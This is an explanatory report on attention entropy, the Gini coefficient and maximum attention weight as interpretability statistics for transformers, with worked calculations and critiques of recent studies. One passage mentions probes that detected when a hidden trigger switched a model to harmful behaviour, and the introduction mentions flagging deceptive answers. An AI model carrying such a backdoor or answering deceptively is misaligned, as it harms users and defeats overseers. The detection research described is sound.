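# Attention Entropy, Gini Coefficient and Maximum Weight as Interpretability Signals

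## What attention weights are and why people summarise them

Attention entropy, the Gini coefficient and the maximum weight are statistics that measure how concentrated a transformer's attention is. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head divides a total weight of one among the tokens it can access. The attention is concentrated if most of that weight is on one or two tokens, and diffuse if it is spread over many.

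Researchers use the three statistics to describe what attention heads do, to choose which heads to delete, to track training, and to flag answers that may be wrong or deceptive. All three are computed from attention weights, so this section begins with how a head produces those weights.

### How one attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the version of attention that later models still use, with variations. At every position in the text, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) that encodes the token there and whatever earlier layers have added. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position receives, and the values contain the content to be weighted.

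To compute the weights at one position, the head takes the query from that position and forms its dot product with the key of each visible position. That is, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The results are the scores, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a function with the name softmax turns them into weights:

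aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Exponentials are positive and the formula divides each one by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The weights that one head at one position places on the visible positions form an attention distribution, which all three statistics summarise.

In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. For a text of T tokens, a head's weights form a T × T table, with one attention distribution in each row and zeros above the diagonal.

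An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the text is "The Colosseum is in", each word is one token, and we are looking at the last position. Its query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key for "Colosseum" is (2, 1, 3, 1), so their dot product is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. Each key has four entries, so the score is 6 / √4 = 3.

| Visible token | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector |
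|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, 1) |
| Colosseum | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (4, 2) |
| is | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (1, 0) |
| in | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (0, −1) |

The exponentials add up to about 26.5, so the weight on "Colosseum" is 20.09 / 26.5, or 0.76. The head then averages the value vectors using the weights. The first entry of the average is 0.76 × 4 + 0.04 × 1, or about 3.1, and the second is about 1.5. Nearly all of the result, (3.1, 1.5), comes from "Colosseum".

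Without the division by √4, the weight on "Colosseum" would be 0.96. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and large ones push softmax into a range where the gradients, the signals that guide training, become extremely small. A head's concentration therefore depends on the size of its scores as well as on which token matches best. Softmax also makes the weights sum to one even when no earlier token is useful. In that case, much of the weight often lands on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink.

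*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), describes what happens to the averaged vector next. Another matrix converts it to the width of the model's main vector at that position, and the head adds the result to that main vector. The running total is called the residual stream. If the residual stream at "in" were (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the matrix turned (3.1, 1.5) into (3.1, 1.5, 0), then later layers would receive (3.6, 0.5, 2.0). Every head adds to the stream, as does every feed-forward block, the other main component of a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the state at any layer, apart from a rescaling step, as the token's starting vector plus everything these components have added. Because each head's output is added separately, an experimenter can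 remove one head and leave the others running.

Elhage and colleagues also conclude from the algebra that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The three statistics use only the Weight column of the table above. If the value vector for "Colosseum" were (0, 0), the weights would be just as concentrated, but the head would add almost nothing to the residual stream. Swapping the weights of "The" and "Colosseum" would also leave all three statistics unchanged, but it would change the averaged vector from (3.1, 1.5) to (0.4, 0.9).

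### From millions of weights to a few numbers

A person can read four weights, but a real model produces far too many to read. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is small by current standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. On a text of 1,000 tokens, each head produces a 1,000 × 1,000 table of weights, so the model produces 144 million entries, about 72 million of them for visible positions. The count grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples it.

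A single text also doesn't reveal much about a head. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, which produces more than half a billion weights even though the sentences averaged only 27.7 tokens. They visualised the weights for individual sentences, but summarised each head across the whole corpus with a handful of numbers. Some of these were routing measures, which describe where attention goes, such as the share of weight that falls on nouns or the average distance between the two tokens. Another was entropy, which measures only how widely the weight is spread.

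Entropy, the Gini coefficient and the maximum weight are all of that last type, and this report calls them "concentration statistics". Shannon entropy is low when the weight is concentrated on a few positions and high when it is spread out. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when all the weight is on one position. The maximum weight is the largest single weight, 0.76 in the example.

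Computing one such statistic for every attention distribution reduces the 144 million table entries to 144,000 numbers, and averaging over positions reduces those to 144, one per head. The procedure needs a single run of the model and no human labels. It also doesn't require deciding in advance which tokens should matter, which is a large part of its appeal but also causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

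### The assumption that focus means purpose

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017, they wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Much of the early work assumed that if a model places a large weight on a token, the token matters to the decision. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, observe that researchers rarely stated this assumption. They add that critics cast doubt on it by changing attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions.

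Most uses of the concentration statistics rest on the related assumption that focused attention is a sign of purposeful or confident processing and diffuse attention is a sign of its absence. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) measures how far each attention distribution is from uniform, which amounts to subtracting its entropy from the maximum possible entropy, and treats the uniform distribution as a state of maximal uncertainty. For image models, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) gives more influence to heads with a high Gini coefficient, on the grounds that spiked attention often corresponds to "focused, semantically meaningful regions".

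The assumption is a reasonable first guess, but there is no strong argument that it must hold. A head that gathers evidence from a whole paragraph has to spread its weight, so *When Context Misleads* (2026) cautions that diffuse attention need not mean confusion. A head can also focus sharply on the wrong thing, as van Dijk himself allows. He hypothesises that a model that lacks knowledge shows near-uniform attention, but that a hallucination (a fluent answer that is false or unsupported) comes from highly concentrated attention on misleading tokens. If so, focused attention can accompany both good and bad answers, and the direction of the effect has to be measured.

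In *MAGIC*, Acharya, Oli and colleagues (2026) studied two medical models that answer questions about images. When the models hallucinated, attention to the words of the question tended to be more concentrated than in sound answers, and attention to the image more diffuse. In one model, though, two of the five image heads with the most significant differences showed the reverse.

A more direct way to check whether concentrated attention means confidence is to compare it with the model's uncertainty about its output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of those probabilities, called output entropy, is a standard measure of that uncertainty. If concentrated attention meant confidence, attention entropy and output entropy should rise and fall together. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language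 Models*, measured both in four small models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest average attention entropy (1.81) but the second-highest output entropy (0.57). A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had by far the lowest output entropy (0.12), but its attention was slightly more diffuse than Llama's. This comparison is weak because it covers only four models, whose average answer lengths ranged from 26 to 431 tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) provides better evidence. It compares the two entropies token by token in models that are learning to reason, and reports only a weak correlation.

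It is safer to treat a concentration statistic as a description of the weights and anything further as a hypothesis. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) states that lower entropy means a more concentrated distribution, but does not identify the attended content or imply better performance.

### Predicting a behaviour and explaining it

The claim that a concentration statistic "is related to" wrong answers can mean two things, which need different evidence. The statistic may predict wrong answers, meaning that its value helps to tell them from right ones. Or it may describe part of what produces wrong answers, so that changing the concentration would change the answer.

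Researchers usually measure how well a score predicts an outcome with AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

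The scores often come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples that multiplies each input by a learned number and adds up the results. The inputs are usually a model's internal activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, but they can also be concentration statistics. Van Dijk, for example, gives his probe one number per head. The probe then learns separately for each head whether focus predicts a correct or an incorrect answer, so a high AUROC alone does not support the view that focus means confidence.

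Experimenters have to intervene on a model to explain its behaviour. One way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution and measures what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. A component may have been contributing even if ablating it has little effect, because backup heads sometimes take over part of its work. Machine learning researchers also use "ablation" more loosely, which can mislead readers. For example, van Dijk's "ablation experiments" delete heads from the inputs to his probe and leave the language model unchanged.

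Activation patching is more targeted. The experimenter runs the model on two similar prompts, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs the second prompt again with one internal activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes such an activation as causally sufficient to produce the behaviour in the new context. This does not show that the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that testing for necessity requires patching in the opposite direction, from a prompt that lacks the behaviour into one that shows it.

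In practice, features that predict a property well can fail to explain the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into many candidate features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing the features common to both changed the output far more than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a similar gap for probes that estimate a quantity. Ordinary least-squares probes recovered the quantity from the activations, but intervening along the directions they found did not have the matching effect on the model.

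Prediction can still be useful without an explanation. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99, although the probes did not explain how the trigger worked. That may be enough for an alarm, but claiming that a model went wrong because its attention was too diffuse requires a fairly specific intervention. Ablating a head is not specific enough, because it removes the head's attention weights and value vectors together and so tests the effect of the whole head rather than the effect of its concentration.

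Even someone who only wants to detect wrong answers has some reason to care why attention entropy separates them from right ones. If it does so only because the wrong answers in the test data happened to be longer, it will stop working on data where they aren't.

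## Computing the three statistics and seeing where they disagree

Entropy, the Gini coefficient and the maximum weight all summarize the same attention distribution, with weights a₁, a₂, …, aₙ on the n visible positions. They differ in how much they respond to large and small weights, so they can rank the same two heads in opposite orders.

### Entropy and the effective number of positions

The attention entropy is

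H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats. In the Colosseum example, with weights of 0.10, 0.76, 0.04 and 0.10, the terms are 0.23, 0.21, 0.13 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.80 nats.

Masking or rounding makes some weights exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm. *LoopVL* (2026), which studies a vision-language model that runs its layers in repeated cycles, uses the standard convention that 0 log 0 = 0, so positions with zero weight contribute nothing to the entropy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) instead uses a stabilising constant of 10⁻¹², which introduces a negligible numerical error.

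Entropy is 0 when one position has all the weight. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives log n as the value for broadly spread attention, and equal weights reach it exactly. In a model that reads from left to right, n has to be the number of visible positions, so the maximum entropy at the fourth token is ln 4, or 1.39, however long the whole text is. This maximum rises along the text, which is one reason raw entropy tends to grow with context length.

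Dividing the entropy H by its maximum, ln n, gives the normalised entropy, H / ln n, which runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is 0.80 / 1.39 = 0.58. It is undefined at the first token, where ln 1 = 0, so an analysis has to leave that token out.

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the effective number of positions. It runs from 1 to n and is usually the easiest version to read. The Colosseum weights have an effective number of 2.2, so they are about as spread out as two equal weights.

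### The Gini coefficient and the Lorenz curve

To compute the Gini coefficient, sort the weights from smallest to largest, multiply each by its rank k, and add up the products:

G = (2/n) Σₖ k·a₍ₖ₎ − (n + 1)/n

Here a₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest weight. For the Colosseum weights the sum is 1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.76 = 3.58, so G = 2 × 3.58 / 4 − 5/4 = 0.54.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, give an equivalent formula and explain it with the Lorenz curve. The horizontal axis is the share of positions, counted from the smallest weight upwards, and the vertical axis is the share of the total weight those positions hold. In the example, the lowest quarter of positions holds 4% of the weight, the lowest half 14% and the lowest three quarters 24%. Equal weights would give a diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve.

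The Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when all weights are equal, to 1 − 1/n, when one of the n visible positions has all the weight. Its maximum is therefore 0.75 with four visible positions and 0.999 with a thousand.

### The maximum weight and the Rényi family

The maximum weight, M, needs no formula and runs from 1/n to 1. It looks unrelated to entropy, but both belong to a family of measures called the Rényi entropies:

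H_α = ln(Σⱼ aⱼ^α) / (1 − α)

The higher the order α, the more the largest weights dominate the result. The formula approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1, and −ln M as α goes to infinity, so the maximum weight M is the order-infinity entropy in another form. The exponential of any of these entropies is an effective number of positions, which is 1/M at order infinity.

Order 2 also appears in work on attention. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) use it to predict whether a model's answer is right, and they derive it from how softmax responds to small changes in the scores. If the score of position j rises slightly, its weight grows at the rate aⱼ − aⱼ². These rates sum to 1 − Σⱼ aⱼ² over all positions, which equals 1 − exp(−H₂). Order-2 entropy therefore measures how easily a head's weights would move if its scores changed.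 Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gradient that reaches the head, which also affects the size of a real training update.

The Gini coefficient is outside the Rényi family, and no formula can convert between it and a Rényi entropy. In the Rényi formula, a weight's contribution depends only on its size, while in the Gini formula it also depends on the weight's rank among the others. Adding positions with zero weight therefore raises the Gini coefficient but leaves every Rényi entropy of positive order unchanged.

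### When the statistics must agree

If one distribution's Lorenz curve never rises above another's and falls below it somewhere, the distribution with the lower curve is more concentrated. *Transform orders and stochastic monotonicity of statistical functionals* (2021) treats agreement with this ordering as the crucial property of any inequality measure. An equivalent check is to compare the largest weight in each distribution, then the sum of the two largest, then the sum of the three largest, and so on. If one distribution's total is at least as large as the other's at every step, it is at least as concentrated. Mathematicians call this relation majorisation, and *Majorization* (2008), a survey, notes that researchers in other fields have repeatedly reinvented and renamed it.

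All three statistics respect this ordering because moving weight from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing their order, always raises entropy, always lowers the Gini coefficient, and either lowers the maximum or leaves it unchanged. When two Lorenz curves over the same number of positions don't cross, a series of these transfers, plus some reordering, turns the more concentrated distribution into the other. *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (2026) notes that most meaningful measures of inequity and equity follow or reverse the majorisation order.

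The weights have to be sorted for this comparison. *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* (2026) gives the vectors (0.40, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.15, 0.45, 0.10, 0.30), which are incomparable under a variant of majorisation that adds up entries in the order listed. When the weights are sorted from largest to smallest, the running totals are 0.45, 0.85, 0.95 and 1 for the first vector, and 0.45, 0.75, 0.90 and 1 for the second, so the first is more concentrated. It also has lower entropy (1.11 against 1.24) and a higher Gini coefficient (0.375 against 0.30). The maximum weight is 0.45 in both, so the three statistics agree only if a tie counts as agreement.

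When the curves cross, the statistics can disagree. For example, suppose A and B are distributions over eight positions. A has one weight of 0.5 and seven of 0.0714, and B has weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and five zeros.

| Statistic | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 0.50 | 0.35 | A |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.67 | 1.10 | B |
| Normalised entropy | 0.80 | 0.53 | B |
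| Effective number of positions | 5.3 | 3.0 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.375 | 0.64 | B |

A's largest weight is greater than B's (0.50 against 0.35), but B's two largest weights have a greater sum than A's (0.70 against 0.57), and B's three largest sum to 1. Both rankings are valid because A has the stronger single focus, while B gives zero weight to more of the text.

Both shapes are plausible in a real model. A could be a head with half its weight on an attention sink and the rest spread evenly over the other tokens. B could be a head that attends only to a person's name, which the tokeniser has split into three pieces. By maximum weight, B is less focused than A.

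Comparing Rényi entropies of different orders shows where the ranking flips. The table gives the effective number of positions at several orders, and a lower number means more concentrated attention.

| Order | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number of nonzero weights) | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 (Shannon entropy) | 5.29 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.99 |
| Infinity (1/M) | 2.00 | 2.86 |

B is more concentrated up to an order of about 2.6, and A is more concentrated above that. In A, the seven small weights contribute 1.32 of the 1.67 nats of entropy, but the maximum weight does not depend on how the remaining mass is divided among them. With a maximum of 0.5 over eight positions, the entropy can be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67 nats and the Gini coefficient anywhere from 0.375 to 0.75.

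### How entropy and the Gini coefficient can part

Entropy and the Gini coefficient both rank B as more concentrated, but Fu (2025), in *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, warns that they can diverge when a head gives up one dominant focus for several secondary ones. This happens in an example with eight positions, where C has one weight of 0.7 and seven of about 0.043, and D has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and four zeros. Going from C to D raises the entropy from 1.19 to 1.28, which means more diffuse attention, but also raises the Gini coefficient from 0.575 to 0.625, which means more concentrated attention.

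Entropy and the Gini coefficient disagree because they respond differently when weight moves between positions. Moving a small amount δ from a position with weight x to one with a smaller weight y raises entropy by about δ ln(x/y), which depends on the ratio of the two weights. The same move lowers the Gini coefficient by 2δ/n times the difference in the positions' ranks, regardless of the sizes of the weights.

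In a long text, the Gini coefficient barely changes when weight shifts among the top few tokens. Suppose a head that can attend to 1,000 positions puts weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens, then shifts to 0.5 on each. The maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the entropy more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69, but the Gini coefficient only falls from 0.9988 to 0.9980.

Fu measured both statistics on the same heads in GPT-2 models trained with and without an easy-to-hard curriculum. Curriculum training raised average entropy by 2.04% and lowered the average Gini coefficient by 0.37%, and both changes indicate more even attention. In the baseline model, layers with lower entropy also had higher Gini coefficients. The paper describes a 12-layer model but reports results for 24 layers, so its figures need some caution. Individual heads could also still move like C and D even though the averages agree.

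Comparing entropy with the Gini coefficient is valid only if both are computed on the same distributions. *LoopVL* calculates entropy for each query (the position doing the attending) and averages the results, but it averages the attention over queries before calculating the Gini coefficient. A disagreement between its two curves could therefore come from this difference in averaging rather than from the statistics.

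### Empty positions

The distribution (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly even over two positions. Adding six positions with zero weight changes some of the statistics a great deal:

| Statistic | (0.5, 0.5) | With six zeros added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.33 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.75 |

The Gini coefficient should rise if the zeros belong to six earlier tokens that the head could have attended to, because the head is then being selective. But the same eight numbers could also be the attention weights for the second token of an eight-token text, where the causal mask hides the six later tokens. In that case the head has spread its weight as evenly as it can, and the Gini coefficient is 0.75 only because the formula was applied to the whole row of the attention table, including the masked positions.

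Padding, the filler tokens that bring texts in a batch to equal length, causes the same problem. Ostmeier and colleagues mask out the rows and columns of padding tokens. Zeros in a valid row don't change entropy or the maximum weight, but normalised entropy and the Gini coefficient must be computed with the correct n.

Pooling a whole table is even riskier. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* sorts all n² weights of a head together and computes one Gini coefficient. In the image models it studies, every patch can attend to every other. In a text model, a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the pooled coefficient would be misleading. If a head spreads its attention evenly at each of four tokens, every row has a Gini coefficient of 0, but the pooled 4 × 4 table has a coefficient of 0.53.

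### Keeping only the largest weights

Another way to handle a long tail of small weights is to discard it. Top-k entropy is the entropy of the k largest weights after they are rescaled to sum to one. It ranges from 0 to ln k, so its maximum no longer depends on the length of the text once at least k positions are visible. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* checks its main results with this variant and another that keeps only the first 256 visible positions. The separation it found between tokens with concentrated and diffuse attention held under each definition.

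The choice of k can change which distribution ranks as more concentrated. With k = 4, distribution A has a top-k entropy of 0.94 and B has 1.10, so A is more concentrated. With k = 5, the values are 1.16 and 1.10, and the ranking reverses. Renormalising also hides how much weight the calculation discards. With k = 2, it keeps 57% of the total weight in A but 70% in B.

It is therefore safer to compute the statistics at several values of k and report the share of weight that each k retains. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does something similar with the scores that link a model's internal features to words in its vocabulary. It calculates entropy over the top 10, 25, 50 and 100 entries and over the full vocabulary. It also measures the share of positive mass in the top k and a top-k Gini coefficient.

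*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* takes a related approach and counts how many positions a token needs to accumulate 50%, 70% and 90% of its attention. A needs one position to reach 50% and seven to reach 90%, while B needs two and three. These counts can be read directly from the Lorenz curves, and they show that the curves for A and B cross, which you can't see from any single statistic.

### Shuffling the weights changes nothing

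None of these formulas uses the identity or location of a token, so swapping two weights in the Colosseum example left all three statistics unchanged. The Gini coefficient sorts the weights first, and neither the entropy sum nor the maximum depends on their order. Hurley and Rickard list this invariance as one of two basic attributes that every sparsity measure must have. It makes sense for wealth, where inequality shouldn't depend on who is rich, but a researcher studying attention usually also wants to know which tokens receive the weight and where they are.

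Suppose a model reads "What is the capital of France", with each word as one token, and a head at the last position places 0.8 on "France" and 0.04 on each of the other five words. The maximum weight is 0.8, the entropy is 0.82 nats and the Gini coefficient is 0.63. If the head instead places 0.8 on "the" and 0.04 on each of the other words, all three values stay the same, even though "France" determines the answer and "the" is only an article.

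The three statistics also don't depend on how far away the attended tokens are. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* pairs normalised entropy with a measure of how far attention reaches across an image, because a head that attends only to nearby patches may focus on a few of them or spread over many. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the tokens with the most concentrated attention sometimes drew on slightly more distant positions than the others, and the results for distance varied with the definition of entropy. This invariance is useful in experiments, because moving a head's weights to other tokens changes what it reads while holding all three statistics fixed.

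### Choosing a statistic

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures from signal processing against six criteria, some of which come from economists' work on inequality. They stated the criteria in terms of wealth:

- **Robin Hood:** taking from the rich and giving to the poor lowers sparsity.
- **Scaling:** multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing.
- **Rising tide:** giving everyone the same extra amount lowers sparsity.
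- **Cloning:** adding an identical copy of the population changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one person is rich enough, making that person richer still raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding people with no wealth raises sparsity.

Only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports that, in the 2009 version of the comparison, one other measure, the pq-mean, also met them.

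The comparison is not a verdict against attention entropy, even though both of its Shannon-type measures fail every criterion. One of them squares the values before normalising and the other doesn't normalise at all. Hurley and Rickard also left their signs unreversed, so that both rise as the values become more even. Applying the criteria to the statistics in this section, with entropy negated and the weights rescaled to sum to one after each change, gives a different picture:

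| Criterion | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Gini | Maximum weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rising tide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bill Gates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Babies | No | Yes, unless one position has all the weight | Yes | No |

The maximum weight can fail the Robin Hood test because a transfer between two smaller weights leaves it unchanged. The other failures all concern the number of positions, and whether they are faults depends on the purpose. Under the cloning criterion, a head that attends equally to 2 tokens out of 10 is as concentrated as one that attends equally to 20 out of 100. That is right for measuring what fraction of the context a head uses, but wrong for measuring how many tokens it attends to. The effective number, which goes from 2 to 20, is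 the better statistic for the second purpose. Hurley and Rickard themselves call cloning an arguable criterion for some applications.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation* uses the Gini coefficient rather than Shannon entropy because its values already lie between 0 and 1 and so combine easily with other scores. One minus the normalised entropy would have the same advantage. The Gini coefficient works best where the number of positions is fixed and fairly small, as in an image model with a set grid of patches. In long texts, its values cluster near the maximum. With 1,000 visible positions, it is 0.999 for a head that attends to only one token and 0.990 for a head that attends equally to ten.

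For text, the effective number and the maximum weight are more informative together. The maximum shows whether one token dominates, but focus on a single word can look weak if the word is split into several tokens. The effective number reflects the whole distribution, but many negligible weights can add up and inflate it. A head like A, where both are high, has one strong focus and a long tail, which neither number would show alone.

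## Correcting for context length, the first token and averaging

A comparison can be unfair even if all three statistics are computed correctly, because three factors can each create or hide a difference in concentration. Texts differ in length, many heads place most of their weight on the first token regardless of the text's content, and any single figure for a model has to average over heads, layers and positions.

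### Longer texts raise the ceiling

The maximum possible attention entropy at the nth token of a text is ln n, which rises from 2.30 nats at the tenth token to 6.91 at the thousandth. Differences in raw entropy between long and short answers therefore partly reflect their lengths.

The usual correction is normalised entropy, which has a maximum of 1 at every context length, but its value still changes with length for most heads. The table shows three hypothetical heads, each following a fixed rule as the number of visible positions grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

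| Where the head spreads its weight equally | Raw entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 |
| Half of the visible positions | 1.61, 3.91, 6.21 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 |
| All visible positions | 2.30, 4.61, 6.91 | 1, 1, 1 |

Raw entropy is stable for the first head, and normalised entropy is stable for the third. Both drift upwards for the second. The first head attends to two tokens throughout, but its normalised entropy falls in longer texts, so a reader who looked only at that measure could think the head was becoming more focused.

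Length also changes the weights. Softmax divides by a sum over all visible positions, so every additional token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token's score is 5 higher than every other token's. With 10 visible positions it receives a weight of 0.94, and with 1,000 it receives 0.13. The normalised entropy rises from 0.15 to 0.93, even though the gap in scores is still 5. The rise reflects a real change, because the head copies less from that token, but it should not be read as growing uncertainty about which token matters.

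Another option is to compute entropy over a fixed window. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* uses the first 256 visible positions, which keeps the maximum entropy at 5.55 nats once the text is that long. Late in a long text, the window covers only the opening, so if a head mostly attends to the previous word, the calculation describes the small share of its weight that falls in the window.

Top-k entropy uses only the k largest weights, wherever they are. In the example with one favoured token, top-10 entropy is 0.34 nats at both lengths, because that token outweighs each of the next nine by the same ratio. This removes the effect of length but hides the fall in the token's weight from 0.94 to 0.13.

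The choice of correction can reverse a finding. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* compares the lowest-entropy fifth of tokens in each response with the highest-entropy fifth. The low-entropy tokens attended slightly further back when the groups were chosen by normalised entropy, but the high-entropy tokens attended much further back when they were chosen by raw entropy. Ranking by raw entropy tends to place tokens from late in a response in the high-entropy group, and those tokens have more text behind them to attend to. The gap shrank substantially when the analysis covered only the first 512 tokens of each response, and differences in distance were also weak with top-256 entropy. The two groups also differed in how many positions they drew on, and this difference held under every definition of entropy, which makes it a much safer result than any about distance.

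Even when responses are limited to 512 tokens, the maximum possible entropy still varies. After a 200-token prompt, it rises from 5.30 nats at the start of the response to 6.57 at the limit. The cleanest remedy is to compare tokens with the same number of visible positions. If the data don't allow that, it is sensible to report both raw and normalised entropy and to be suspicious of any difference that appears in only one.

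### Entropy and accuracy in long reasoning

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models on puzzles that require tracking an exact state through many steps. In one, the model must rearrange a list by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the new list after every swap. Accuracy falls steeply with depth, the smallest number of operations that solves the puzzle. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of puzzles with a depth of 10 or less and 6.6% of those deeper than 50. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of the state because attention spreads more thinly as the reasoning gets longer.

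To test this, they measured attention in five open-weight models. They computed the raw entropy of each head in bits, averaged it over heads, and compared it with accuracy at each step. The correlation was about −0.70, ranging from −0.68 to −0.74 between models. Entropy also rose steadily, by 0.023 to 0.031 bits per step depending on the model.

These numbers may be weaker support than they appear because, as Guo and colleagues caution, entropy and accuracy both depend on depth. That shared dependence can make them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, if entropy correlated with depth at 0.85 and accuracy with depth at −0.85, those two relationships alone would produce a correlation of −0.72 between entropy and accuracy.

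They offer one piece of indirect evidence that depth isn't the whole explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.74 in the last. This is compatible with their theory, but entropy might also follow depth more closely in the later layers.

The slope has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise follows from the growing ceiling, but argue that the measured slope exceeds the ceiling's growth after position 50. That comparison only works if each step adds about one position, and here each step writes out a whole list. Over 30 steps, a slope of 0.023 adds up to 0.7 bits. The ceiling rises by one bit whenever the text doubles in length, and writing out 30 lists would normally double it more than once. The growth in length could therefore account for the entire slope.

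In their own error model, the measured growth in entropy accounts for only about 11% of the required increase in error per step. The rest would have to come from falling attention to the tokens that hold the state, which they did not measure separately. A better test would compare correct and incorrect steps at the same depth and position in the text. Detectors of wrong answers similarly need to control for answer length.

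### Why the first token attracts so much weight

Attention sinks distort the statistics even when all the texts have the same length. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that sinks complicate interpretability in general.

The practical importance of sinks became clear when researchers tried to reduce the memory used in text generation. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues kept only a sliding window of recent tokens in a model's memory. The model's predictions became drastically worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the window. Keeping four of those first tokens in memory restored performance, although they carried almost no meaning.

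One explanation is that the sink lets a head do nothing when no token is useful, even though its weights must sum to one. Every later position can attend to the first token, which makes it "a natural dumping ground" (*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Weight placed there adds little to the head's output if the sink's value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output is then what it would produce from the other tokens alone, multiplied by one minus the sink weight, so a sink weight of 0.9 reduces the output to a tenth.

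In another explanation, the sink carries information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a small two-layer model in which a group of tokens attends to a separator. The separator's value vector adds the same tag to each token, and the second layer uses the tag to find the group and average it. Discarding this sink would remove part of the computation. Both explanations could be right for different heads, and the length of the sink's value vector helps to show which one applies.

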